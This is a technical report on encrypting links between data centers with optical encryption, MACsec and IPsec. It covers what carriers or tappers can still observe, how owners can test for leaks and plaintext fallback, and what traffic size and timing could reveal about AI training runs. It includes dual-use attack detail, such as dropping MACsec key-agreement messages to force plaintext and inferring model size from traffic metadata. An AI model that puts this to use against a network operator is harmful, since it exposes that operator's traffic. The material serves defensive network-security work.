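A customer can hide its Ethernet frames from the carrier by using its own equipment to put the Ethernet signal into OTN frames and encrypt the payload before handing it over. The carrier delivers the payload still encrypted. It can see the circuit's identifiers and assigned capacity, but not the traffic load.

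This works with payload-only OTN encryption but not usually with FlexOsec, which would end at the carrier's first OTN switch. The carrier also has to sell a suitable handoff. Colt accepts OTN signals at about 10 Gb/s (OTU2) and 100 Gb/s (OTU4), so a customer that wanted 800 Gb/s would need eight OTU4 handoffs or a newer interface.

A customer can also lease spectrum, a band of optical frequencies on a fiber the carrier already uses. The customer connects its own transponders to the carrier's multiplexer, and the carrier's amplifiers boost the customer's light along with everyone else's. An 800 Gb/s signal typically needs about 150 GHz, so a 600 GHz lease would have room for four.

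On leased spectrum, the customer can run FlexOsec with its own keys, much as on dark fiber. A carrier that split off some of the light and decoded it would learn only what someone tapping the fiber could.

Long routes complicate this arrangement. ITU-T describes most practical networks as all-optical sections joined by equipment that converts light into electrical signals and back. If the customer's signal crosses one of those conversion points, the customer needs either its own regenerator there or a carrier's regenerator that can pass on the encrypted payload without a key.

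A customer with an Ethernet handoff can also hide its load by using a MAC Privacy channel or constant-rate IPsec. Neither requires a special service from the carrier, but the customer needs routers or gateways that can run the chosen method at full speed.

### Carrier Ethernet and IP services

Services that use the carrier's own switches or routers restrict the choice further. MACsec can cross a switched Ethernet service, but Cohen (2024), in *Re: IEEE MACsec*, warns customers to check that the carrier supports it, because carriers tend to dislike unexpected additions to frame headers. Cohen used to work for a carrier that moved customers who needed MACsec to a layer 1 service, and believes most carriers still did not support it on switched services in 2024. A contributor to another discussion at NANOG (2024), a network operators' group, recommends MACsec over leased wavelengths and says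 some switched services are also advertised as compatible, but had not tested them. MACsec's key-agreement messages normally use an address that switches don't forward, so the customer may have to configure a different one. The carrier may also need to read the VLAN tag, which Cisco routers can leave unencrypted. On an IP service, only IPsec can protect the traffic from one site to the other.

The table summarizes these services for a customer who holds all the keys and runs all the equipment at its own sites.

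| Service | Encryption the customer can run from site to site | What the carrier or fiber owner can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Dark fiber | Optical, MACsec and IPsec | Wavelengths and optical overhead, by tapping |
| Leased spectrum | Optical, MACsec and IPsec | Wavelengths, and optical overhead by tapping |
| Wavelength with an OTN handoff | Payload-only OTN encryption, MACsec and IPsec | OTN identifiers and assigned capacity |
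| Wavelength with an Ethernet handoff | MACsec and IPsec | MAC addresses, frame sizes, timing and load |
| Carrier Ethernet | IPsec, and MACsec if the carrier supports it | MAC addresses, any outer VLAN tag, frame sizes, timing and load |
| Carrier IP | IPsec | Gateway addresses, packet sizes, timing and load |

The last column assumes the customer uses every method in the middle column, without constant-rate padding.

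### IPsec inside MACsec inside optical encryption

A customer with dark fiber can use all three layers at once. The gateway encrypts the server's packet with IPsec. The router then uses MACsec to encrypt the outer IP header, the IPsec sequence number and the routing messages that IPsec left readable. The transponder encrypts all of that again, along with the MAC addresses, the MACsec packet numbers, the key-agreement messages and the idle characters.

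A tapper on the long-distance fiber would learn no more and no less than if the customer used only optical encryption. The inner layers become useful where the outer ones end:

| Observer's position | Encryption still in place | What the observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| On the fiber between transponders | Optical, MACsec and IPsec | Wavelengths and optical overhead |
| On the cable between a transponder and a router | MACsec and IPsec | MAC addresses, packet numbers, key-agreement messages, frame sizes and idle characters |
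| Inside a border router | IPsec | Gateway addresses, sequence numbers, priority marks and routing messages |
| Inside an IPsec gateway | None, unless the servers encrypt their own data | Complete packets |

Someone tapping the cable between the router and the transponder can work out a packet's original size to within a few bytes, even when both IPsec and MACsec are in use. IPsec turns a 1,500-byte packet into one of 1,556 bytes, and MACsec turns that into a 1,606-byte frame, so the observer can subtract both overheads.

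The layers protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen password only if different people hold the keys. Suppose a carrier runs the optical encryption, the customer's network team runs MACsec, and its security team runs IPsec. An intruder with the carrier's keys could decrypt the optical signal and measure the frames, but would need the other two sets of keys to read the data. If a single server managed all three sets, an intruder who broke into it could remove every layer.

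Separate equipment also limits the damage from design mistakes. All three layers normally use AES-GCM, so a flaw in the cipher would affect them all. A more likely problem is a fault in one product, such as a transponder that repeats a nonce after restarting. MACsec and IPsec would still protect the content, because the router and the gateway generate their own nonces.

### A test on the owner's link

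An owner can check what its link reveals by recording the signal with and without traffic and comparing the two. The test needs measurements at both the handoff, which is the cable between the router and the transponder, and the long-distance fiber, where the owner can insert an optical splitter. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the main signal by about 0.46 decibels, which most links can tolerate, but inserting it interrupts service.

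An ordinary packet-capture computer can record addresses and frame lengths at the handoff. It usually discards idle characters and may discard flow-control frames, so the owner needs an Ethernet analyzer to record those. On the long-distance side, the owner needs a spectrum analyzer and a spare receiver that can decode the optical format but has no decryption key.

The procedure would be as follows:

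1. Record both points for ten minutes with no customer traffic. Leave routing, key agreement and management software running.
2. Send test traffic between known servers for ten minutes. Use several packet sizes and priorities, alternate ten seconds of traffic with ten seconds of silence, and put an easily recognized phrase in the data.
3. Stop the traffic and record for another ten minutes, to separate the effects of load from changes that would have happened anyway.
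4. List every readable field, and note whether its value or its rate of change differed between the quiet and busy periods.
5. Search the recordings for the servers' addresses, site names and the test phrase.

Many fields change constantly without revealing the link's load. On a 400 Gb/s link with FlexOsec, each of the four frame numbers should rise by about 153,000 per second whether or not the link is busy. A MACsec packet number might rise by only a few per second on a quiet link, but by 15.9 million per second when the link is half full of 1,500-byte packets. Between these two loads, the share of idle characters in the MACsec signal would fall from nearly 100% to about 50%, while the optical power and width should stay the same.

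The search for addresses and phrases can expose configuration mistakes. If the test phrase appears at the handoff on a link that uses only MACsec, the router may be authenticating frames without encrypting them. If the phrase is absent but the servers' IP addresses appear, the operator may have turned on MACsec's confidentiality offset. Juniper's *Configuring Advanced MACsec Features* explains that some operators use the offset to balance traffic across several links, and that a 30-byte offset exposes port numbers too. For IPv4, those 30 bytes are the 2-byte EtherType, the 20-byte IP header and the first 8 bytes of the TCP or UDP header.

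*EVPN MACsec* reports part of such a test, which EANTC, a network-testing laboratory, ran in 2025 on a link between routers using MACsec with a 256-bit key. A packet capture showed that the equipment encrypted the routing messages and MPLS labels as well as the customer's data. EANTC did not compare a quiet link with a busy one.

A customer that leases a wavelength usually can't put a splitter on the carrier's long-distance fiber. It can still record the traffic at the handoff to see exactly what the carrier receives. To check the carrier's optical encryption, it would need the carrier's cooperation or a laboratory test with the same model of transponder.

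### Fallback to plaintext

An owner should also test what happens when encryption fails, because some equipment can keep sending traffic without it. By default, Juniper's MACsec devices drop everything except key-agreement messages if the two ends have no working session. An operator can instead choose the "should-secure" setting, which sends that traffic as plaintext without MACsec headers. Juniper recommends the default whenever possible and describes the alternative as a choice for service providers that value availability over security.

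Google Cloud's *Modify fail-open behavior* describes the same choice for customers who connect their networks to Google's by a dedicated link. By default, the link drops all traffic if Google's router and the customer's cannot agree on keys, but customers can choose to let traffic through unencrypted.

Ordinary mistakes can trigger the fallback. Juniper's key chains, for example, switch to a new key at a set time, so the two routers need synchronized clocks. An attacker may also be able to trigger it deliberately. Key-agreement messages are easy to recognize because their headers are unencrypted. Someone who inserted equipment into the link, as a carrier could, could discard those messages and let everything else through. After a few missed messages, the routers would end the session and start sending plaintext. A tapper who only collects leaked light cannot discard messages this way.

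A fallback key is a safer way to keep the link running. Juniper lets operators configure one, which the routers use if their primary keys don't match, so traffic continues to flow with MACsec encryption.

To test the fallback, the owner can change all the configured keys at one end so they no longer match, then send harmless test traffic and record what crosses the handoff. The recording should contain key-agreement messages but no customer frames. The test is worth repeating after restarting a router and after switching to its backup processor, which EANTC did not try.

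The other layers need similar checks. Deutsche Telekom says that nobody can turn off encryption in its optical service and that the customer receives an alarm if the keys don't match, but a customer should confirm that traffic stops as well. With IPsec, a common danger is that if the tunnel fails, the routers may send packets unencrypted over a backup route to the same servers. Running two layers reduces the harm if either one fails. If MACsec falls back to plaintext while IPsec still works, an observer can read the gateways' addresses and the routing messages, but not the servers' data.

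## What could size, timing and volume reveal about AI work?

On a link that uses only MACsec or IPsec, an observer could probably tell when a large training run starts and stops, and how often and how much data the sites exchange. The observer might also estimate the model's size from the amount of data, but that estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Fixed-rate optical encryption would hide all of this and reveal little more than the link's capacity. No one appears to have published a test of these inferences on an encrypted link between data centers, so the evidence consists of arithmetic and experiments on other kinds of traffic.

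### A 2-terabyte exchange

Suppose two sites are training one model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and each site keeps a full copy. At each training step, each site computes a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change. The sites then synchronize by exchanging and averaging their gradients.

At two bytes per parameter, each site sends 2 TB. Eight 800 Gb/s links can carry 6.4 Tb/s in each direction, so an exchange at full rate takes:

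T = (10¹² × 2 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 6.4 Tb/s = 2.5 seconds

AI clusters commonly use RDMA, which copies data directly from one machine's memory to another's. With 4,096 bytes of data in each packet, one exchange takes about 488 million packets in each direction, or 61 million per link. RDMA's fields typically bring the IP packet to 4,140 bytes. MACsec turns this into a 4,190-byte frame, and IPsec turns it into a 4,196-byte packet. With either method, overheads lengthen the burst to about 2.6 seconds.

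Someone tapping a link that uses only MACsec would see mostly idle characters, then 2.6 seconds of almost uninterrupted 4,190-byte frames, then idle characters again. They could subtract 50 bytes from each frame for the Ethernet and MACsec fields and, if they guessed the traffic was RDMA, another 44 bytes for its headers. Multiplying the remaining 4,096 bytes by the number of frames on all eight links would give a total of 2 TB.

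If the sites synchronize every 30 seconds, each link's packet number rises by 61 million per exchange, and its readable 32 bits wrap around after about 70 exchanges, or 35 minutes. An observer could therefore track the total volume for months, apart from gaps at key changes, by reading the number every half hour instead of recording every frame. Tapping one of the eight links might be enough, because routers usually try to spread traffic evenly and a spectrum analyzer can count the wavelengths.

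| What the observer wants to know | MACsec | IPsec | Fixed-rate optical encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per exchange | About 2 TB each way | About 2 TB each way | Hidden; the links could carry up to 24 TB in 30 seconds |
| Interval between exchanges | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Hidden |
| Start and end of the run | Visible to within one interval | Visible to within one interval | Hidden |
| Installed capacity | 6.4 Tb/s | 6.4 Tb/s | 6.4 Tb/s |

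The regular rhythm would help the observer recognize training. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on the design of AI networks, describes language-model training traffic as bursty and highly predictable, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is smoother overall but random in its details.

Volume would help too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that gradients are about as large as the model itself, while inference (running a finished model for users) needs to move only the users' input and the model's output. If a million users each received 100 four-byte tokens (pieces of words) per second, their traffic would be 3.2 Gb/s, or 0.05% of the capacity in the example. The difference would be smaller if the operator also split inference between the sites, because intermediate results would then cross the link.

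A ten-day run would produce 28,800 exchanges and 57.6 petabytes in each direction. An observer who knew the sites' computing capacity, perhaps from satellite images, could multiply it by the length of the run to estimate how much computation the training used. This may be more reliable than an estimate of model size, because it doesn't depend on what the bytes represent.

### From burst size to model size

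To work out the size of the model, the observer has to divide the burst by the number of bytes sent per parameter, which varies between training systems. The answer also depends on how the sites share the work and what else is using the link. The same 2 TB could mean any of the following:

| What the 2 TB contains | Parameters in the model |
|---|---|
| Gradients at 2 bytes per parameter | 1 trillion |
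| Gradients at 4 bytes per parameter | 500 billion |
| Gradients at 1 byte per parameter | 2 trillion |
| Only the largest 10% of the gradient values, at 6 bytes each including their positions | 3.3 trillion |
| Gradients at 2 bytes per parameter, with 90% of them sent twice | 526 billion |
| Gradients at 2 bytes per parameter from two equal jobs | 500 billion each |
| Gradients at 2 bytes per parameter, exchanged around a ring of four sites | 667 billion |
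| A full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter | 143 billion |

An observer could rule out some of these with other evidence. For example, a checkpoint normally travels in one direction, while gradients travel in both.

The way GPUs combine their gradients makes the calculation easier. NVIDIA describes a three-step method called hierarchical all-reduce. The GPUs at each site first add up their gradients, which leaves each GPU holding part of the total. The sites then exchange and combine these totals, and finally each site distributes the result among its own GPUs. Only one combined gradient has to leave each site, however many GPUs the site has. The size of the burst is therefore proportional to the size of the model but reveals little about the number of GPUs. With more than two sites, the amount sent depends on how they are arranged. In a ring of S sites, each one sends 2(S − 1)/S times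 the size of the gradient.

This proportion no longer holds if the sites split the model instead of each keeping a full copy. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centers, compares the two approaches. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers. The sites send activations (the intermediate results passed from one layer to the next) forward and the corresponding gradients back. The volume depends on the amount of text in each step and the width of the layers, not directly on the number of parameters.

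An observer who mistook activations for gradients could misjudge the size of a model such as Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. With the training settings in *CrossPipe*, processing one text sequence in each of 128 parallel copies would send a total of about 17 billion activation values across a boundary between layers. If each copy processed 16 sequences per step, the total would be 275 billion values in each direction, and the observer would underestimate the model's size by about a third. If the operator doubled the amount of text per step, the observer would overestimate it. The traffic pattern might reveal the training method, since the sites would make many smaller transfers during each step.

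Overlapping communication with computation also changes the traffic pattern. A training system can start sending the gradients for the last layers while the GPUs are still calculating those for earlier layers. Spread over 20 seconds, the 2 TB would use an eighth of the link's capacity instead of filling it for 2.5 seconds. An observer could still find the total by adding up the traffic over a whole 30-second cycle, but would have to identify the cycle first. Methods that synchronize only once every hundred steps or more would lengthen the interval between synchronizations, perhaps to an hour.

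### Lost packets

An observer can also count the same data twice when the sender has to resend it. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) simulated two sites with 32 GPUs each and a 5-millisecond delay between them in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*. A 250 MB gradient transfer arrived while GPUs at the destination were exchanging 4 GB among themselves. The destination switch ran out of memory and dropped about 91% of the transfer, so the sender had to resend about 90% of it.

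The switch dropped these packets after they had crossed the long-distance link, so someone tapping that link would have counted about 475 MB instead of 250 MB. In another simulation, with 16 transfers at once, the senders retransmitted all the data twice, which would triple the observer's estimate. RDMA's own packet numbers could reveal the repeats, but MACsec and IPsec encrypt those numbers.

Scazzariello and colleagues propose storing the overflow at the destination so the sender doesn't have to resend it. Their system is meant to speed up training, but it would also make an observer's count more accurate. The evidence comes from simulations and a laboratory prototype, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen on real links between sites.

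The same simulation shows that an observer who sees only part of an exchange can greatly underestimate the model's size. The 250 MB transfer came from a model with 24 billion parameters, whose complete gradient would be 48 GB at two bytes per parameter. An observer who mistook this transfer for the whole gradient would conclude that the model had 125 million parameters.

### Several jobs and storage copies

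A company may run several training jobs across the same link. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a similar problem in a data center's power meter readings. Its model adds the power used by one dominant training run to that used by smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The smaller training jobs have rhythms in the same range as the dominant run's, so they can produce false signs of it.

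On a network link, the observer would see the jobs' combined traffic. If one job synchronized every 30 seconds and another every 42 seconds, the observer could probably separate them with a long recording, even though their bursts sometimes overlapped. Separating dozens of similar jobs would be much harder, especially if their steps varied in length.

The largest connections have far more capacity than the eight links in the example. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second (Pb/s) between pairs of regions, or 2,500 to 7,500 times as much. At 16 Pb/s, the 2 TB exchange would take one millisecond. That capacity would require at least 20,000 wavelengths of 800 Gb/s each, spread over hundreds of fiber strands. Someone who tapped one strand might still see a regular rhythm, but couldn't reliably estimate the total traffic by scaling up what they saw.

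How the operator assigns traffic to wavelengths also affects what a tapper can learn. *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (2026) simulates a router that gives training traffic strict priority over all other traffic. The other traffic mostly fills wavelengths that carry no training traffic. If an operator did the same on a real link, a tapper could study the training traffic with little other traffic mixed in.

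Storage copies could also confuse the observer. @Scale's *AI Impact on Backbone*, a summary of a talk about Meta's network, reports that copying data between regions, keeping it up to date and running inference across regions have helped increase traffic by 30–50%. Meta manages the growth partly by scheduling bulk transfers, and a transfer at regular times might look like synchronization.

Checkpoints are especially easy to confuse with gradients. A copy of the trillion-parameter model's weights at two bytes each would be 2 TB, exactly the size of one exchange. A full checkpoint also includes values the training software needs to continue, and can take about 14 bytes per parameter. *Transparent Multi-NIC Routing for Large AI Models* (Sukhau, 2025) reports that Meta's checkpoints have grown from gigabytes to terabytes and sometimes petabytes, and that Meta has to reload them within seconds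 after a crash. If the checkpoint came from the other site, an observer might see the regular bursts stop, a large transfer in one direction, and then the bursts again. This would be a fairly clear sign that a run had failed and restarted.

### Recognizing training from network records

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which took place inside a computing cluster. The researchers tried to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform that rents GPUs to many customers. The operator couldn't see the customers' software, so the researchers used network records listing the source, destination, size and time of each transfer.

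The method first groups GPUs that communicate with each other, because GPUs in different jobs normally don't. It then uses long gaps between transfers to separate one training step from the next. Within each step, it counts how many transfer sizes each pair of GPUs uses. A single size suggests pipeline parallelism, while several sizes suggest a gradient exchange. The end of the gradient exchange marks the end of the step.

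Jiang and colleagues used one minute of records to find all 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. They also correctly identified the type of communication between every pair of GPUs in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. Their reconstructed timeline for another 1,024-GPU job was within 0.3% of the job's own records. These are strong results, though they come from the company's internal jobs, for which the researchers could check the answers.

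Much of this method would fail on a routed link with MACsec or on an IPsec tunnel. All the frames or packets would have the same pair of addresses, so the first stage would treat all the jobs as one. The observer also couldn't count transfer sizes for each pair of GPUs. The search for gaps needs only timing, so it might still find the training steps if one job dominated the link. The rest of the method would be more plausible if the operator bridged the sites under MACsec or used IPsec in transport mode, because the observer could then read the servers' addresses.

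Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties expect the same loss of detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspectors tapping the connections of individual chips or those between servers and racks. It warns that taps farther from the chips capture less, and that encryption could reduce this further. A link between data centers is even farther from the chips, and an outsider would lack the cooperation an inspector could demand.

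Two smaller experiments came closer to what an outsider could observe. In federated learning, several devices train a model on their own data and send updates to a central server, much as two sites exchange gradients. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) used packet sizes, directions and timing to distinguish two broad families of model: convolutional networks, often used for images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. The best of its three classifiers identified all 23 test recordings correctly, and the other two made one mistake each. But all the devices were programs on a single PC.

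*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with three devices on an encrypted Wi-Fi network. Its classifiers had F1 scores of 98–99% on familiar kinds of model and 88–91% when the test included unfamiliar ones. The F1 score counts both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 100%.

In the harder test, coarse measures such as packets per second scored 80–93% alone, while finer ones such as the distribution of packet lengths scored only 51–72%. This may help an observer of a large link, because coarse patterns should survive mixing better than details of individual packets. However, Shuvo and colleagues assumed that each device trained only one model, and they used MAC addresses to separate the devices. Their features were also worse at distinguishing models within the same family, so the result is weak evidence that an observer could tell one large language model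 from another.

Power measurements provide further evidence that training has a recognizable rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of a single Nvidia H200 GPU 930 times, for five seconds each. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then altered the training programs in four ways to make them look like inference, and an improved detector still identified training at least 99% of the time for three of the four. The update at the end of each step was particularly easy to recognize. That update happens close in time to the exchange of gradients, but a measurement on one GPU doesn't include the mixing of traffic that happens on a shared link.

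### Experiments on encrypted tunnels

Most research on encrypted traffic concerns people using phones and web browsers. *A Web Traffic Analysis Attack Using Only Timing Information* (2014) describes an attempt to identify which web page someone was visiting through an encrypted tunnel, such as one using IPsec, from the timing of packets alone, without their sizes. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ethernet and wireless tunnels, and 58% of the time on Tor, which routes traffic through several relays to conceal its users. It also worked when one page followed another without a visible break.

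Padding every packet to the same length would not have stopped this attack, but the tunnel carried only one person's browsing. A full 800 Gb/s link carries about 24 million of the example's RDMA packets each second, and the gap between two packets may depend on hundreds of unrelated transfers.

Regular communication between machines is probably a better comparison for AI training. *Using Markov Models and Statistics to Learn, Extract, Fuse, and Detect Patterns* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that used packet sizes and timing to identify a protocol inside an encrypted VPN tunnel. Electricity grids use that protocol to send frequent, regular measurements. Training traffic is also regular, but it comes in huge bursts instead of a steady stream of small messages.

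Other methods depend on information that IPsec hides. In *The Dark Side(-Channel) of Mobile Devices* (2017), Conti, Li and colleagues surveyed 59 studies of phone and tablet traffic and judged that most of the methods would not work under IPsec. Gibson and Clouse ignored port numbers because IPsec hides them, so they had to treat all packets sent from one machine to another within a certain time as a single flow. In tunnel mode, an observer also couldn't tell the machines apart.

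High scores also call for caution because some classifiers that supposedly work on encrypted traffic may have been reading plaintext. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) examined the datasets that researchers use to test classifiers. They counted 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016, a popular dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic, as unencrypted because they found none of three common encryption protocols. The true figure may be lower, since a VPN can encrypt traffic with a different protocol.

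Wickramasinghe and colleagues also ran 348 experiments in which they hid parts of the packets from leading classifiers. They found that classifiers can rely on details of a particular recording, such as server names or the starting values of counters, instead of learning what distinguishes one application from another. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) similarly argues that accidental features of the recordings in the same VPN dataset give classifiers a shortcut. In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025), Lin, Meng and colleagues report that one existing classifier had an F1 score of either 50% or 90%, depending on whether they blanked out the address fields.

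MACsec on a routed link and IPsec in tunnel mode would remove most of these shortcuts, so a high score on the older datasets is weak evidence of what an observer could do against either one. The critique by Wickramasinghe and colleagues doesn't cover classifiers that use only size and timing, and those matter most for an interconnect.

Those classifiers can still work on modern traffic. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tested several methods on strongly encrypted web connections after removing the server names. One older method, LEXNet, was right 76–87% of the time, and the most useful information came from the sequence of packets. However, the classifiers received each connection separately, and an observer of an encrypted link between data centers usually couldn't separate the connections.

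### Whisper Leak

A well-known attack on AI traffic targets chatbot conversations, not training. Language models usually send their answers a few tokens at a time, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages reflect the text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could use this to identify a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers studied 28 models from several companies.

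The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to every model 100 times. For comparison, they also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained three types of classifier to recognize the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing. They report that the best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, though their detailed results show only about 13 at that level. The score measures how well a classifier finds the target conversations without raising false alarms.

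For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile. For several models, the projected share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would cause that drop. A test of this size can't show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000, and McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading the results cautiously.

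The experiment is still good evidence that encrypted messages can reveal a conversation's topic when an observer can isolate that conversation. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack that tries to recover entire conversations. The attacker sends many prepared questions to a chatbot and records the traffic, then uses the recordings to train a model that matches traffic patterns with meanings.

Neither attack would be easy to repeat on a link between data centers. If each answer uses 160 kb/s, an 800 Gb/s link could carry five million answers at once, and even 1% of its capacity would be enough for 50,000. An observer of a routed MACsec link or an IPsec tunnel would first have to sort the packets into conversations, which neither experiment tested. Someone nearer the user, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi network, could use either attack much more easily.

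Grouping tokens also weakens the attack. McDonald and Bar Or found that sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, though one OpenAI model remained vulnerable. Software that combines many users' answers into larger messages before sending them between sites could have a similar effect.

### Weights and training data

Metadata reveals almost nothing about the values of a model's weights. If every gradient value takes two bytes, the sites send 2 TB per exchange whether the values are large or small. An observer who measured 28,800 exchanges would get roughly the same size each time. To steal the model, an attacker would need the encryption keys or access to a machine where the data is unencrypted.

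A training dataset of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each would be 60 TB, and copying it over the eight links would take 75 seconds. An observer might notice the transfer and measure its size, but couldn't tell whether it contained books, computer code or backup files. The observer might be able to guess its purpose from the timing, since a 60 TB copy made shortly before months of regular bursts might well be training data.

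If gradients are compressed, traffic volume could reveal something about the progress of a training run, though not the weights. Some compression methods send only the values that exceed a threshold, so the amount of data depends on how much the model is changing. An observer might see the bursts shrink as training settles down, or grow suddenly when something goes wrong. An operator could prevent this by sending the same number of values each time.

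## What does each layer cost, and which do operators use?

On a fast link between data centers, encryption at any of the three layers uses little bandwidth and adds little delay. For a packet with 4,096 bytes of data, optical encryption uses no extra capacity, MACsec uses less than 1% of the line rate and IPsec uses about 1.3%. Most of the cloud companies that describe their own links use MACsec, although optical encryption adds fewer bytes and hides more. The most likely reason is that MACsec comes with the routers they already buy.

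### Added bytes

If an Ethernet frame takes up L bytes of the line, including its preamble and gap, and encryption adds A bytes, the added bytes use this share of the line rate:

Share = A ÷ (L + A)

For the RDMA packet in the training example, L is 4,178 bytes: 4,096 of data, 44 of IP and RDMA fields, 18 of Ethernet header and checksum, and 20 of preamble and gap. For the smallest Ethernet frame, which is 64 bytes long, L is 84 bytes.

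| Encryption | Bytes added to the RDMA packet | Share of line rate | Bytes added to the smallest frame | Share of line rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOsec | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| MACsec without the channel identifier | 24 | 0.57% | 24 | 22.2% |
| MACsec with the channel identifier | 32 | 0.76% | 32 | 27.6% |
| IPsec in tunnel mode over IPv4 | 56 | 1.32% | 54 | 39.1% |
| IPsec inside MACsec with the channel identifier | 88 | 2.06% | 86 | 50.6% |

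FlexOsec adds no bytes because the transponder sends the FlexO overhead whether or not encryption is on, and the tag and frame number go into fields that would otherwise be empty. Adva Network Security claims the same for its OTN equipment, which also exchanges keys through an existing OTN channel. IPsec adds 56 bytes to the larger packet instead of 54 because of alignment padding. An IPv6 outer header would add another 20 bytes.

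An 800 Gb/s link full of these RDMA packets carries 784 Gb/s of data without encryption, 778 Gb/s with MACsec and 774 Gb/s with IPsec. In the training example, MACsec would lengthen each 2 TB exchange by about 20 milliseconds and IPsec by about 34.

The percentage overhead is much higher for the smallest frames. MACsec cuts the maximum rate at which an 800 Gb/s port can send them from 1.19 billion per second to 862 million. But training traffic consists mostly of large packets. Even if each site sent a minimum-size acknowledgment for every data packet it received, MACsec would take only 1.5% of the line rate in each direction and IPsec 2.5%.

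IPsec often adds more overhead on ordinary business links. In *Comparing Encryption in Transit Options*, written for the network provider Megaport, Tucker expects around 10% in typical deployments, which would be about right for packets averaging 450 bytes. Tucker also blames fragmentation, which happens when the extra headers make a packet too long for the path and a router has to split it. An operator that controls both ends of an interconnect can avoid fragmentation by allowing longer packets.

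### Delay

Most published statements about delay come from vendors, and independent measurements seem to be scarce. Adva claims that optical encryption adds only nanoseconds, while MACsec and IPsec add significantly more because they run at lower speeds and sometimes in software. That explanation fits many IPsec gateways but not MACsec in an 800 Gb/s router port. Microsoft's *Double encryption* reports "no measurable link latency increase" from MACsec in its network hardware. Microsoft's *Network encryption planning for enterprise-scale* also says that MACsec doesn't slow Microsoft's own equipment, but advises customers to ask their suppliers about theirs.

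A receiver that checks all data before releasing it must wait for the authentication tag, and the minimum for this part of the delay can be calculated. MACsec puts the tag at the end of each frame, so the receiver must wait for the whole frame, which takes 42 nanoseconds for the RDMA packet at 800 Gb/s. IPsec takes about the same. FlexOsec sends each tag in the next FlexO frame, so the wait is about 6.5 microseconds.

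Optical encryption can therefore be the slowest of the three if the operator checks data before using it, though the FlexO standard makes this optional. None of these delays matters much over long distances. A delay of 6.5 microseconds is the time light takes to travel 1.3 km through fiber, about a thousandth of the distance from Wisconsin to Atlanta. On a 20 km campus link, the same delay would add 6.5% to the travel time, which an operator might care about.

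### Power

Suppliers publish the power consumption of whole coherent modules but rarely the part that encryption uses. Cisco's 800 Gb/s modules use under 28 W for 800ZR, designed for about 120 km, and under 30 W for the longer-reach 800ZR+, according to the company's presentation *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics* (Nowell and Roberts, 2026). For the next generation, which runs at 1.6 Tb/s, Nokia (2026) gives targets of about 32–35 W for 1600ZR and 38–40 W for 1600ZR+.

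These figures give a rough upper limit on the power used by encryption inside a module. At 800 Gb/s per wavelength and 30 W per module, the modules at both ends of one of Meta's 16 to 48 Pb/s connections between regions would use 1.2 to 3.6 megawatts. Meta's Prometheus cluster will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt, so the modules on one such connection would use less than 0.4% as much power as the cluster, and encryption would account for only part of that.

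Antony and colleagues reached roughly 2 Gb/s per processor with software IPsec using parallel security associations. At that rate, encrypting a full 800 Gb/s link would take about 400 processors at each end, so an operator at this scale would have to use dedicated hardware.

### The fastest hardware

Ciena demonstrated optical encryption at 1.6 Tb/s at a trade show in March, according to Rallies (2026), a news aggregator. BriefGlance's *Ciena Showcases AI-Driven Networking Advances at OFC 2026* identifies the 1.6 Tb/s product as WaveLogic 6 Extreme. Like Ciena's earlier encrypting modem, it sits in a transponder.

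Meta connects its regions through switches with 800 Gb/s ports and protects those connections with MACsec. Lightwave's *Marvell sampling 5-nm Alaska C X9340P secure 1.6T Ethernet PHY* (2022) describes a 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet chip with built-in MACsec that customers could already test. Such a chip sits on the circuit board between the router's main chip and its ports.

IPsec's speed depends on where the encryption happens. Tucker reports that cloud companies commonly limit their VPN services to about 1 Gb/s per tunnel, so filling one 800 Gb/s link would take about 800 tunnels. Purpose-built gateways are faster, but all the traffic still has to pass through them.

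An operator can avoid this bottleneck by encrypting at the servers. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* explains that PSP, Google's alternative to IPsec, runs on each server's network card where the card supports it. Each card then encrypts only its own server's traffic, so total encryption throughput grows with the number of servers.

### Coherent modules with built-in MACsec

Marvell argues that putting MACsec in a router is expensive. Space on the main switching chip is scarce, and a separate encryption chip on the circuit board usually needs another chip beside it to clean up the signal. Either way, an upgrade can mean taking the router offline, whereas a technician can easily replace a module.

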